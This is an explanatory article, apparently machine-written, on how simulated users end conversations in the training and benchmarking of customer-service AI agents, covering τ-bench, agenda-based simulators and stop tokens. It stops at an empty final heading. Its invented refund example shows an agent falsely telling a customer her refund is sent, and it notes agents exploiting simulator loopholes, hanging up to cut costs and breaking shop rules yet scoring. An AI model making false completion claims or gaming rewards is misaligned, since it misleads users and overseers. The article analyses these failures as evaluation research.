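# How language-model user simulators end conversations, and what agents trained on them learn

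## Who ends a simulated conversation, and why it matters for training

A user simulator is a program that plays the part of a person in a conversation with an AI system. Today it is usually a large language model working from a short brief that describes who the customer is, what she wants and how patient she is. Developers use simulators to test, and increasingly to train, the systems that answer customers, rebook flights and troubleshoot phones. The simulator usually also ends the conversation. If it does so one message too soon, a refund can go unpaid, and the training procedure will count the failure against a system that was handling the request correctly.

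### The parts of the arrangement

The system under training or test is the agent, a language model that talks to the user and may call tools, which are functions for tasks such as looking up or cancelling an order. Several later projects draw on the version of this arrangement in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). In its imaginary shop, the agent's tools work on a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. GPT-4 plays a customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees, so the agent has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. One instruction describes a woman who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money.

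The simulator's information is also incomplete. It receives the agent's messages but none of the traffic between the agent and the tools, so all its information about the database comes from the agent.

A complete conversation is called an episode. When it ends, a program compares the final state of the database with the state that correct handling would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages contained any figures the customer needed. The reward is 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise. Checking only the outcome is appealing because the conversation can take any course. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can still score 1 if it breaks the shop's rules by issuing a return without asking the customer's permission.

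The agent's policy is its learned way of choosing the next message or tool call, given everything it has seen so far. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and error. In a common version, the training program runs the same task several times, scores each episode and compares each score with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make the messages and tool calls in above-average episodes more probable and those in below-average episodes less probable. Over many rounds, the agent produces more of whatever tended to precede a high score.

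This takes many conversations. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sampled eight episodes per task and went through its tasks fifteen times, or 120 conversations per task. Hiring people for that many conversations would be too expensive, but a language model makes them affordable. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a successor to τ-bench, the simulated user cost about six cents per task.

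### Four ways for an episode to end

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes two older ways an episode can end. In classic reinforcement learning, the environment ends it when the agent reaches a goal, fails or uses up its steps. When developers train a language model on single answers, the model ends the episode itself by producing a token that marks the end of its text. A conversation with a simulated user fits neither description well, because a second language model takes part.

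In the simplest design, the simulated user ends the conversation. In τ-bench, the episode ends as soon as the simulator writes the reserved string ###STOP###, and is then scored. The case for this design is that real people end their own conversations. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which trains language models to imitate users, treats a person's departure as a frequent sign that the conversation has run its course, and adds that people typically leave without giving the assistant explicit feedback. A realistic simulator therefore needs to end conversations at the right point. But the stop string is sampled text, and Yao and colleagues ran the τ-bench simulator at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves much of the word choice to chance. The same exchange could therefore end on one run and continue on the next.

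The agent can also end the conversation. In *SIM-UT* (2026), a framework for testing medical triage chatbots, the episode ends if the chatbot escalates the case to a human clinician. Barres and colleagues have a test mode with no user, in which the agent receives the customer's problem as a ticket, operates every tool itself and writes a stop marker when it has finished. Letting the agent end the conversation is riskier when there is a live user, because it could hang up on a difficult customer.

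Almost every system also has a turn cap, a fixed limit after which the software ends the episode, because two language models can go on exchanging messages indefinitely. The limits vary widely, and systems count different things. SIM-UT allows the simulated user 10 turns, and Qian and colleagues allowed 16 turns of interaction in training. *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests models that explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients, allows up to 100 turns. τ-bench allows 30 agent actions, including tool calls, so an agent that makes 12 look-ups before replying to the customer has used two fifths of its limit.

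Finally, something outside the conversation can check whether the goal has been reached. The simplest case is a game such as the Twenty Questions task in *LMRL Gym* (2023), where the episode ends when the guesser names the hidden word. Qian and colleagues use a more elaborate check in an exercise where the agent must discover what is missing from a vague request. One model call writes the user's reply without seeing the list of missing details. A separate call is given the list and marks off each detail that the agent's question covers. The episode ends when the list is empty or, by default, after 20 steps.

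Commercial testing tools offer the same option. According to DeepEval's *Stopping Logic* documentation, the simulation ends by default once the conversation meets a written expected outcome. Developers can substitute their own rule, such as stopping once the agent has called the refund tool. That rule works for a customer who only wants a refund, but it would cut off one who also wanted an exchange, so it depends on the developer correctly defining when the conversation is done.

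A check outside the simulator can also rely on judgement, and then it can err much as a simulator can. In DischargeBench, an orchestrator separate from the simulated patient raises a flag when the session seems complete. The software ignores that flag until the conversation has reached ten turns, so that the orchestrator cannot end the session after the opening exchange.

Most systems combine several of these ways of ending a conversation. In SIM-UT, a conversation ends when the user is satisfied and leaves, the chatbot escalates, or the ten turns run out. If a log records only that the conversation ended, readers can't tell which of these happened.

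### Termination and truncation

Reinforcement learning has terms for part of that difference. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software interface between learning algorithms and their environments. It defines termination as an ending that depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure at the task. In truncation, the experimenters stop the episode at a time limit, though it could have continued. The software's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, widens truncation to cover any condition imposed from outside the problem, which is the more useful sense for conversations.

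The distinction matters because many learning algorithms estimate how much more reward the agent can expect. After a termination that amount is zero, but after a truncation the algorithm should use its estimate of what would have followed. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race. If the race terminates after the last lap, a driver may cross the line in a way that would lead to a crash a second later, because the race is over by then. If the experimenters only stopped recording after the last lap, the driver should learn to cross the line as though the race continued. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) had already argued for this separation, and for using the estimate whenever something other than the environment itself ends an episode. Older software reported both kinds of ending through one "done" signal, and programs that relied on it treated arbitrary cut-offs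 as real endings.

A turn limit can be either a termination or a truncation. In Twenty Questions, the limit is a rule of the game, and the guesser's prompt includes the number of questions already asked, so running out of questions is a termination. A cap of 30 actions on a customer-service conversation is a truncation, because it comes from the experimenters' budget and is unrelated to the customer's problem.

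A stop signal from a simulated user is harder to classify. Formally it is a termination, because Yao and colleagues define the environment to include the simulated user as well as the database. But if the simulator stops by mistake when the order can still be returned and the agent is about to return it, the ending is as arbitrary as a time limit relative to the customer's problem. The software cannot detect this, so it records a termination.

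### Right and wrong endings

Two questions sort the possibilities: whether the task is finished, and whether the conversation has ended.

| | Conversation has ended | Conversation continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Task finished** | Right ending | Non-termination, if nothing remains to be done |
| **Task unfinished** | Premature stop, false success, or a real failure by the agent | Work in progress |

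In a premature stop, the simulator ends the conversation while the agent can still complete the task but needs at least one more turn to do it. In a false success, the simulator ends the conversation as a satisfied user would, although the agent has not done the task. In non-termination, the simulator continues the conversation when nothing remains to be done.

The crowded cell also includes correct endings. If an agent wrongly refuses a refund, repeats the refusal and loses the customer, the customer was right to leave and the agent has failed. A task can also count as "finished" even if nothing has changed. In one τ²-bench task, a customer will cancel his order only if the shop can refund him to a gift card. If it cannot, the finished state is an unchanged order.

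### One refund, several endings

In an invented example, a language model plays Dana, a customer who has received a $40 kettle and wants to return it for a refund to her card. The agent works under the retail rules of τ²-bench, which require it to list the details of any change to the database and get an explicit yes before making it. They also forbid it to send a message and call a tool in the same turn. A proper return therefore takes at least four steps: the agent proposes the return, Dana agrees, the agent calls the return tool, and the agent reports back. The order's status changes from "delivered" to "return requested" only at the third step.

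When all goes well, the agent writes, "I can return the kettle and refund $40 to your card. Shall I go ahead?" Dana answers, "Yes, please." The agent calls the tool and tells her that the return is set up and she will get an email with instructions. Dana thanks it and adds the stop signal. The status is "return requested" and the reward is 1.

If Dana instead answers the same question with "Yes, please, and thanks for all your help!" and the stop signal is in that message, the stop is premature. The agent has followed every rule and would have made the tool call next, but the conversation is over, so the order's status is still "delivered" and the reward is 0. A language model can easily make this mistake because a polite yes sounds very much like a goodbye. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) supplies the missing rule in its instructions to the simulated user: giving consent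 does not complete the task, which is complete only when the agent has reported the actual outcome. A stop is also premature if Dana was supposed to change her address too and leaves before mentioning it, because the agent never learns about the second request.

In a false success, Dana says yes and stays on the line, but the agent skips the tool call and writes, "Your refund is on its way." Dana cannot see the tools, so she believes the agent and leaves happy. The database is unchanged and the reward is again 0. This time the agent deserves the 0, though a reward based on Dana's satisfaction would have reinforced the false claim. A real customer might also have left at this point and found out from her card statement. One more question from Dana might have prompted the agent to make the call, so the ending again deprived it of a turn. Unlike in the premature stop, though, the agent made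 a false claim.

In the last variant, the agent does everything right, but Dana does not end the conversation. She and the agent keep exchanging thanks and good wishes until the episode is cut off at the thirtieth action. This is non-termination. The return is already recorded in the database, but the extra turns waste computation, and in each one the agent could change something it should have left alone. Whether the agent loses its reward depends on how the designers score a truncated episode. Some may give no reward to an episode without a stop signal, even when the agent has completed the task correctly.

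### Whose error it was

In all these cases, when the simulator ends the conversation determines which actions the agent can still take. Unlike an error by a judge who only reads finished transcripts, ending the conversation at the wrong moment changes the transcript itself, and the end-state check then scores the resulting state.

After a premature stop, a false success or an agent's wrongful refusal of the refund, the order reads "delivered" and the reward is 0. The simulator causes the first failure and the agent causes the third, while in the second the agent makes a false claim and the simulator accepts it, but the reward is the same in each case. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about simulators that leave out part of their brief, where the assistant appears to fail but the simulator is at fault.

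The transcript can help a reader judge whether Dana's early exit was the simulator's error, but the reader can't be sure, because the answer depends on what the agent would have done next. It seems most likely that the agent would have made the tool call, but it might have returned the wrong item, and nobody can check because the conversation ended first.

The error can also favour the agent. Suppose the customer with the gift-card condition ends the conversation just before the agent would have cancelled his order against his wishes. The order is unchanged, which is the correct final state, so the agent scores 1 if only the database is checked.

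## Rule-based simulated users before 2023: goodbye acts, turn limits and the first policies that hung up

Dana's early exit came from sampled text, but before 2023 most simulated users followed hand-written rules, including one for when to say goodbye. These endings were easy to predict and debug, but the users could have only very limited goals.

### Goodbye at the bottom of the list

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated user built to train a spoken tourist-information system without recorded conversations. The simulated user works with dialogue acts, short codes for what an utterance does, such as inform(drinks=beer) or request(phone). Each conversation starts with a randomly generated goal, made up of constraints on the venue and pieces of information to obtain. The program turns each constraint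 into an inform act and each wanted item into a request act, then stacks them in a list called the agenda, with bye() at the bottom.

At each turn, the user takes one or more acts off the top of the agenda and says them. The system's reply can push new acts onto the top, and the program deletes any request the system has already answered.

In their worked example, the user wants the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer, so the agenda holds three inform acts, three request acts and the goodbye. The user opens by asking for a bar serving beer, which uses up two acts. The system takes this as a request for a wine bar and asks about price. The program puts two new acts on top of the agenda, a correction about the beer and an answer about the price, and the user makes the correction first. When the system later suggests Murphy's on Main Square, the program deletes the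 requests for a name and an address, leaving only the request for the phone number and the goodbye. The user asks for the number, gets it and says, "Thanks, goodbye!"

This ending is reliable because the goodbye is the last item on the agenda, and politeness can't move it earlier. If a simulated user leaves at the wrong moment, a developer can print the agenda and see why.

This guarantee depends on the rules, though. The number of acts the user says in one turn is random and can be as high as the number left on the list. If only request(phone) and bye() are left, a draw of two would make the user ask for the phone number and say goodbye in the same message, which is very close to what Dana did. Schatzmann and colleagues favour small numbers, so this should be uncommon, but a developer who wants to rule it out has to keep bye() for a turn of its own. The guarantee also requires a rule that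 puts a question back on the list if the system ignores it.

The larger limitation is that an agenda tracks only what the user still has to say. For a tourist who wants a phone number, the agenda empties at nearly the same time as the task is finished. Dana's last necessary line is "yes", and the agent makes its tool call after that. An agenda that listed only her request, her consent and a goodbye could therefore end the conversation too early every time. The designer would have to add a request for confirmation that the return is set up.

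This simulated user also cannot leave out of frustration with items still on its list. False success remains possible because the user checks what the system tells it only against its own constraints. It will turn down a wine bar that violates them, but it cannot tell when a phone number is wrong.

The design worked for its modest purpose. Schatzmann and colleagues gave the system 20 points for a successful conversation and subtracted 1 for every turn. Average scores levelled off at about 14 after roughly 25,000 simulated conversations. In a trial that followed, 40 people held 160 conversations with the trained system, which found a correct venue in 145 of them (90.6%) despite a speech recognition word error rate of about 30%. The trial provides little evidence about endings, however, because a conversation counted as successful if the system recommended a venue that met all the constraints,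 regardless of how the conversation ended.

### A system that does best by hanging up

In that design the user closes the conversation, whereas in older work the system did, and its designers had to decide what cost to assign to closing. Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000) treated dialogue design as an optimisation problem and illustrated it with a system that only has to obtain a date. The textbook chapter *Dialogue and Conversational Agents* retells the example, and Barzilay's lecture slides *Dialogue Systems* (2004) work through the costs.

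The system has two blanks to fill, a day and a month. It can ask for the day, ask for the month, ask for both, or close the conversation and submit the form as it stands. The right action depends only on which blanks it has filled and with what. That gives 411 states: 366 complete dates, 12 months without a day, 31 days without a month, a start and an end.

The designers charge the system for three things:

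C = W_i N_i + W_e N_e + W_f N_f

N_i is the number of interactions, including the goodbye. N_e is the number of values the speech recogniser got wrong, and N_f is the number of blanks still empty at the end. The W's are weights that the designers choose. p_open is the chance of getting a value wrong after the open question "Which date?", and p_sep is the chance after a separate question about the day or the month. People answer open questions in more varied ways, so p_open is presumably higher.

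The table gives the expected penalty for three strategies, using invented figures. Each turn adds 1, each error 10 and each empty blank 4. p_sep is 0.1 and p_open is 0.3 on the clear line, and they are 0.4 and 0.6 on the noisy line.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Clear line | Noisy line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close at once | W_i + 2W_f | 9 | 9 |
| Ask "Which date?", then close | 2W_i + 2p_open W_e | 8 | 14 |
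| Ask for the day, then the month, then close | 3W_i + 2p_sep W_e | 5 | 11 |

The system should ask two separate questions on the clear line, but its best strategy on the noisy line is to say goodbye before asking anything.

Comparing the rows gives the general conditions. Separate questions cost less than the open one when p_open − p_sep > W_i / 2W_e, so that the improvement in accuracy outweighs the extra turn. (The textbook chapter reverses the subtraction.) Closing at once costs less than separate questions when p_sep > (W_f − W_i) / W_e, the condition on Barzilay's slides, but it must also cost less than the open question, which requires p_open > (W_f − W_i/2) / W_e. With the weights above, these two thresholds are 0.30 and 0.35. If the error rates were 0.32 for separate questions and 0.34 for the open one, closing would cost 9, separate questions 9.4 and the open question 8.8, so the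 open question would be the best choice.

Hanging up at once can be the best policy even on a clear line. If the designers lower the penalty for an empty blank from 4 to 1 and change nothing else, hanging up at once on the clear line carries a total penalty of 3, against 5 for asking separate questions, even though the recogniser gets nine values in ten right. A learning algorithm that hung up on every caller would then be correctly minimising the cost function. Whether that is absurd depends on the weights. If a wrong date really does more than twice as much harm as no date, refusing to guess over a terrible line is reasonable.

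Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert later trained a flight-information system on tens of thousands of conversations with a simulated user. This system's cost function included a measure of success, and the best strategy was to greet the caller, ask questions that narrowed the search, look up flights, present them and only then close. If the search found no flights, the system asked the caller to relax a condition and searched again. The simulated user chose each reply based only on the system's latest action, so it had no record of whether its goal had been met and could not have reliably decided when to leave.

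### When another turn is worth its cost

The date example has a separate penalty for each blank and each error. Most later systems judge the whole conversation once, which makes the choice between stopping and continuing simpler to write down.

Suppose success earns a reward R, failure costs a penalty F and every turn costs c. The task is unfinished, so stopping now counts as a failure and is worth −F. If the conversation continues, it will last k more turns on average and succeed with probability p. Continuing is therefore worth

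pR − (1 − p)F − ck.

This is better than −F when

p(R + F) > ck.

The left side is the expected gain from possible success, including the penalty avoided, and the right side is the reward lost to the extra turns.

In Schatzmann and colleagues' point scheme, R = 20, c = 1 and there is no failure penalty. A system with an even chance of success in six more turns should continue, because 0.5 × 20 = 10 is more than 6. If it has one chance in four and needs eight more turns, it should hang up, because 0.25 × 20 = 5 is less than 8. A failure penalty of 20 reverses the second decision, because success is now worth 40 points more than failure and 0.25 × 40 = 10 is more than 8. The system would then lose 18 points on average by continuing and 20 by stopping.

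The penalty only has this effect if hanging up counts as a failure. If the software instead records an abandoned conversation as having no result and scores it 0, continuing must be worth more than 0, and the condition becomes p(R + F) > ck + F. With the same numbers, eight more turns are worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 70%. A harsher penalty then makes the system abandon more callers, though the designers may have intended it to make the system try harder.

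τ-bench gives a reward of 1 or 0 and does not penalize extra turns, so the right side of the original inequality is zero. An agent therefore never gains by giving up while it has any chance of success. When a conversation ends too soon, the likely causes are the simulated user and the cap on actions.

### Booking a film ticket

*A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (Li, Lipton and colleagues, 2016) combines an agenda with an explicit verdict on each conversation. The simulated user wants to buy film tickets, and its goal is drawn from 280 labelled conversations. It might want two seats for *Deadpool* in Seattle at nine tomorrow evening, and might also need to find out which cinema is showing the film.

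A conversation's status is no outcome yet, success or failure. It has no outcome until the agent sends the act inform(taskcomplete), meaning that it has gathered everything and is ready to book, or until the turns run out. When the agent sends that act, the simulator checks that its agenda is empty and that the tickets match the goal. To succeed, the agent must answer all the user's questions and book the right tickets within the maximum number of turns. Anything else is a failure. The sample runs set the maximum at 40, and the counter goes up by two per exchange, so each side gets about 20 messages.

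Because this arrangement bases the reward on the list of unanswered questions, the user can sound satisfied at the end of a conversation that counts as a failure. In one sample conversation, the user wants three tickets for *10 Cloverfield Lane* and asks which cinemas and starting times are available. A rule-based agent asks its fixed list of questions and says it has booked the tickets, but never says where or when. The user says, "Thank you." The agent thanks the user in return, and the program records a failure because the user's two questions are still unanswered.

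It also makes the agent responsible for most bad endings. An agent that announces completion too early fails the check, and one that never announces it reaches the turn limit. In both cases, the agent fails because of behaviour it can change.

One exception is when no film in the database satisfies the user's constraints. Even if the agent correctly says that it cannot book a ticket, Li and colleagues count the conversation as a failure. They acknowledge that one could call it a success, but say that their choice has little effect on comparisons between algorithms. That seems right for comparisons, since the same conversations count as failures for every algorithm. Their learning curves also show the best achievable success rate, which is the share of goals that the database can satisfy.

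The choice matters more for what the agent learns. When the user's wish is impossible, p is zero, so under the inequality the agent does best by ending the conversation as quickly as possible. A correct "no" counts as a failure and earns no more than booking the wrong film in a conversation of the same length, so the agent has no reason to prefer it. In τ²-bench, by contrast, leaving the gift-card customer's order unchanged counts as the right result.

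Li and colleagues list average reward among their measures but give no values for success, failure or a turn, so readers can't work out from the paper when their agent should give up. In their printed code, if the agent sends a "closing" act, the simulator ends the episode but leaves the status at "no outcome yet", although the text treats every unsuccessful conversation as a failure. They do not say whether the trained agent could choose that act. If it could, and if the status carried no penalty, the agent could have ended conversations without penalty, as described above.

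Rules like these are tedious to write for every new domain. Li and colleagues discuss learning the simulated user from data instead. They call rule-based simulation a safe way to train agents, and warn that agents can easily learn the loopholes in a learned simulator, so that conversations that should fail are counted as successes.

Their own samples show that rule-based simulators have this problem too. In a simpler task, where the agent identifies a film from partial descriptions, the simulated user often made mistakes about the critics' rating, and all the trained policies learned to ask for it several times. In one conversation, the user answers 7.5 twice and then 4.0. Asking again may have been sensible with an unreliable simulated user, but it would only have irritated a person who had given the right rating the first time.

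### A user who loses patience

The simulated film-goer never gets irritated and will answer the same question until the turns run out, so repeating a question lowers the agent's reward only by the penalty for each extra turn. Zhang, Yin and Li (2021) argued in *Towards Emotion-Aware User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue* that this patience leads to worse policies, because real people show their dissatisfaction by leaving. They added emotions to an agenda-based user of the same kind.

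At every turn, the program checks for five events. Three annoy the user, namely a conversation that has passed a set length, a reply unrelated to the user's goal, and a question the user has already answered. The other two are a relevant reply and information volunteered before the user asked for it. Each event raises or lowers six emotions by amounts from a table, adjusted for the user's personality, and the emotions fade over time. The program then rescales the emotions to sum to 1. If anger, disgust, fear and sadness together exceed 0.5, the user quits with a set probability, p_term. Otherwise the agenda supplies the next act as usual.

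The threshold therefore depends on the balance of the user's feelings, not their strength. A user with 0.10 anger, 0.05 happiness and no other emotion is barely annoyed, but she may leave because two thirds of her feelings are negative. Leaving is also partly random, so two agents could make the same mistakes and only one of them get to finish the conversation. If p_term were 0.2 (Zhang and colleagues do not report the value they used), about a third of users would still be there after five turns above the threshold.

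Zhang and colleagues trained agents to book films and taxis with two kinds of simulated user, one that could quit the conversation and one that never did. The table shows the share of conversations that succeeded, averaged over five runs.

| Training epoch | Films, never quits | Films, can quit | Taxis, never quits | Taxis, can quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45.2% | 42.5% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| 200 | 61.1% | 57.4% | 28.3% | 21.4% |
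| 300 | 63.2% | 59.0% | 33.2% | 32.4% |

Success is lower with the quitting user in five of the six comparisons. This is unsurprising, because each agent faced the kind of user it trained with, and some of the quitting users left early. Zhang and colleagues did not test both agents with the same users, which would be needed to tell whether training with impatient users produces better agents. The other measurements give little sign that it does. On the film task at epoch 300, unrelated replies made up 7.9% of detected events with the quitting user and 4.2% with the patient one, while repeated questions barely changed, at 14.6% and 15.3%.

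An impatient user does change which policy is best. Suppose an agent, scored as in the tourist system, can either ask careful questions for six turns and succeed 70% of the time, or rush through in three turns and succeed 50% of the time. With a patient user, the careful policy is better, earning 0.7 × 20 − 6 = 8 points compared with 0.5 × 20 − 3 = 7 for the quick one.

Now suppose the user is already past the threshold and quits with probability 0.2 after each turn. She stays for all six turns of the careful route only 26% of the time, so that route is worth roughly nothing, even counting the turns saved when she leaves. She stays for the three turns of the quick route 51% of the time, so it is still worth about 2.7 points and the agent should rush. This is a useful lesson if real customers are that impatient, but if they would happily have answered six questions, training has made the agent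 careless for no reason.

The quitting probability therefore needs to be based on evidence about when people leave, and so does the quitting behavior of language models that later developers instructed to play impatient users. Zhang and colleagues had fifteen volunteers hold up to 50 conversations each with the system and rate their emotions at every turn, then adjusted the emotion tables by hand to match. This loosely tied the simulated user's moods to those of real people, but it didn't establish how annoyed someone has to be before hanging up.

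## Stop tokens written by prompted language models, 2023 to 2024

In Zhang and colleagues' simulator, a program decided at random whether an annoyed customer left. From 2023, developers increasingly had a language model write the simulated user's lines, including the stop token that ended the conversation. This saved a lot of work, because a sentence in the prompt could replace the agenda or table of emotions that each new domain used to need. But when a simulated user left at the wrong moment, developers no longer had an agenda to check for the cause.

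### A user who runs out of questions

*Baize* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write both sides of conversations for training an open chat model. The prompt template contains a topic, usually a question from Quora or Stack Overflow, and a short description of a human and an AI assistant discussing it. The only instruction about the ending is that the human will stop when they have no more questions. ChatGPT then writes the whole conversation in one go.

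ChatGPT writes both sides of the conversation, so the transcript ends when it stops writing, after one of the assistant's answers. In a sample that Xu and colleagues print, the human has a Google Play account that isn't working. The human's fourth question is what to do if clearing the app's cache doesn't help. The assistant suggests reinstalling the app, as it did in its first answer, and the conversation ends without the human saying whether the account works.

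It hardly mattered if ChatGPT ended a conversation too early, because Xu and colleagues used the conversations as examples for a model to imitate and did not score whether the human's problem was solved. An early ending lost them a question and an answer. The first conversations averaged between 3.6 and 3.9 exchanges, and 111,500 of them cost about $100. The price was low partly because one call produced a whole conversation. With a separate call for every turn, they would have had to pay for the earlier messages again each time.

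### An END tag that closed conversations early

Kong, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *PlatoLM*, thought that ChatGPT was unconvincing when it played a human user. They trained a smaller model on real people's questions to ChatGPT, taken from the ShareGPT collection, and had this simulator talk to ChatGPT. The chats were open-ended, so they had no task, such as a booking or refund, whose completion could end them.

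Kong and colleagues considered two ways to let the simulated user decide when to end the conversation. The first, which they call "soft control", is an instruction in the prompt like the one in Baize. They rejected it because people in their data often changed the subject, which made it hard to tell whether someone who stopped asking had finished or only paused. The second was to add an END tag to the person's last message in each training conversation so that the simulator would learn to write it. They attribute the tag to Baize as well, but the template that Xu and colleagues print doesn't include one. Kong and colleagues report that conversations with the tag frequently end within one or two rounds, but they don't give a rate.

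Kong and colleagues attribute the early endings to the data. In ShareGPT, 81.73% of conversations have ten rounds or fewer, and 53.91% of those have only one or two, so about 44% of all conversations end within two rounds. A simulator that imitated ShareGPT's users perfectly would also leave within two rounds almost half the time. Kong and colleagues considered this a fault because they wanted long conversations to train on.

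Leaving early would be a much worse fault in an errand with a fixed number of steps. Suppose a simulator had learned only the average rate of leaving and ignored what the agent said. To lose 44% of conversations in two rounds, it would have to leave with a probability of about 0.25 after each round. In a return that takes five rounds, it would have four chances to leave early and would stay through all four only 0.75⁴ = 32% of the time. A real simulator would presumably take some account of the content, but the length of strangers' chats with ChatGPT still doesn't indicate how long a return takes.

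Kong and colleagues settled on "hard control", in which the software clears the history and starts a new conversation once the current one exceeds 2,048 tokens. Truncating conversations this way seems to have done little damage. A chat model trained on 10,000 of them scored 5.33 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat graded by GPT-4, while one trained on the same number of Baize conversations scored 3.95. The two datasets differ in far more than their endings, so this comparison doesn't show that cut-offs work in general. A truncated chat about history is still usable training data, but a task such as a refund fails if the conversation stops halfway.

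### "Thanks" as a goodbye

Sekulić, Terragni and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, worked with users who had tasks to complete, such as booking a restaurant. Some of their experiments used ConvLab2, an existing toolkit in which a program still decided when the dialogue was over. The decision depended on the purpose of the user's message, and by default the program ended the dialogue if the user expressed thanks. Sekulić and colleagues give the example "Thanks for booking my flight. I also need a hotel", which would have ended the conversation before the user could get the hotel.

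The default stopping rule may have been fairly harmless with older simulated users. In Schatzmann and colleagues' example, the tourist says thanks and goodbye together, once the agenda is empty. A language model is more likely to thank the agent halfway through, as people do. The rule would then end the conversation early, and the simulated user would get less done than one with the same goal who didn't say thanks until the end. Anyone measuring how many users reached their goals would have blamed the simulator or the booking system for a fault in the stopping rule.

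Sekulić and colleagues removed thanks from the list of reasons to end a conversation and reran the experiments from an earlier paper that had used the same setup. They could fix the mistake because it was in a rule they could read and change. If a language model determines when a conversation ends, a developer can rewrite the prompt but can't be sure what effect the new wording will have.

### How a conversation ends in τ-bench

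In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues let the language model that simulates the customer decide when to end the conversation. The software looks only for the string ###STOP### and doesn't interpret what the customer means, with a cap on agent actions as a fallback. The task with the water bottle, the pet bed and the office chair shows how much can depend on when the model writes the string.

The instruction for this customer, Mei Davis, also has her ask how much money she would save either way, and describes her as in debt, sad and very brief. She can't see the agent's tool calls, so her only evidence that the return is done would be the agent's statement that it is.

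To earn the reward, the agent has to register the water bottle's return, with the refund to Mei's credit card, and change nothing else. Its messages also have to contain "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts she could save. The agent misses the reward if Mei leaves before it registers the return, or if she agrees to the return but leaves before hearing the second amount. Her brevity may make an early exit more likely, since a terse customer has little reason to stay once she has the better offer.

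Yao and colleagues checked their instructions by running each retail task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and examining the tasks with little or no success. This should catch an instruction that makes the customer leave early every time. It could miss one that makes the customer leave early one time in ten, because the task would look only slightly harder than it is.

These occasional exits matter more for pass^k, the measure of reliability that Yao and colleagues introduced, which is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task k times out of k. GPT-4o succeeded at about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%, which they take as a sign that it is inconsistent. Much of the variation between attempts probably begins with the simulated user, because the instruction and the starting database are the same every time, and they ran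 the agent at temperature 0 and the simulated user at 1.0. They wanted this variation because a good agent should cope with the same request in different words. But if the simulated user left too early in 5% of episodes, even a flawless agent would have a pass^8 of 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

They also read through one GPT-4o run of all 115 retail tasks, 40 of which failed. They attributed four failures to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction and the other 36 to the agent. They had no category for customers who left at the wrong time. In seven of the 36, the agent dealt with only part of the request. For example, one customer wanted wrong addresses corrected in all her orders, but the agent checked only one. The agent can fairly be blamed for that, but the customer presumably also left without asking about her other orders.

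Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated user may reason badly, forget things or stray from its instruction. In one conversation, the customer accepts the lamp the agent recommends, without checking that it has the right features. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers make such mistakes too, and that the agent's job is to deal with them. This seems reasonable for the lamp, because the agent could have recommended the right one, but not when the customer has already ended the conversation, because the agent can no longer help.

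### Three tokens in τ²-bench

Barres and colleagues print the instructions for the simulated user of τ²-bench in full. The simulator should continue until the task is complete, and it can end the conversation with one of three tokens. It writes ###STOP### if "the instruction goal" is satisfied, ###TRANSFER### if the agent has transferred the customer to someone else, and a third token if the situation is out of scope, meaning that the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue.

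With three tokens, a log can show why a conversation ended, not only that it did, but the reason is only as reliable as the simulator's choice of token. That choice also has no obvious effect on the score. Barres and colleagues list five kinds of check for success, including the state of the database and what the agent told the customer, and none of the five checks which token ended the conversation.

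The transfer token gives the agent some control over the ending. Under the retail rules, an agent that can't handle a request has to call a transfer tool and then send a fixed sentence telling the customer to hold on. The simulated customer sees the sentence but not the tool call, so an agent that sent the sentence without calling the tool would probably still end the conversation.

The out-of-scope token lets the simulator end a conversation when the customer's brief doesn't cover something the agent asks. Suppose the agent asks Dana whether she wants her refund on her card or on a gift card, and her brief doesn't specify. If the simulator made up a preference, the refund could go to the wrong place through no fault of the agent. The simulator could use the token instead, but the same instructions have it treat missing information as unknown, so it could also answer that Dana doesn't mind.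 It has to judge which gaps are serious enough to end the conversation, and a low threshold would end conversations over trivial questions.

Even the condition for the ordinary stop string can be unclear. The customer who would only accept a refund to a gift card may have to leave with his order unchanged. It is debatable whether this satisfies his goal, but he hasn't been transferred and his brief isn't missing anything. A language model would probably write ###STOP### because the conversation is over, but doing so would go beyond the wording of the condition.

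The wording also leaves open what counts as evidence that the goal is satisfied. In the shop, the simulator must rely on what the agent writes. The telephone support tasks are better in this respect because the customer can check his own phone with tools. In the sample conversation, John Smith has no service. According to his brief, he will consider the problem solved when the status bar shows a signal. He turns off airplane mode at the agent's suggestion but still has no signal. He then removes and reinserts the SIM card, and the status bar shows full strength.

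At this point John reports the good news and thanks the agent. The agent says goodbye, and John replies with a second thank-you that ends with the stop marker. This is a safe way to finish because the agent gets a turn after learning that the problem is solved, but the format doesn't require it. In Yao and colleagues' formal description, the stop string is the user's entire message. Here it comes at the end of an ordinary message, after "Have a wonderful day!", so a simulator can also attach it to a message that still needs a response, as Dana did with "Yes, please".

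John leaves once his phone has service, which is also what the software checks at the end. In the retail tasks, the user's reason for leaving can differ from what the software checks, as it did when Dana believed the false claim about her refund. This may be one reason Barres and colleagues found simulator errors that ruined the task half as often in the telephone tasks as in the retail ones, though they counted errors of every kind. They also ran the simulator at temperature 0, so the same exchange should usually end the same way, even when that ending is wrong.

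### An early comparison with real people

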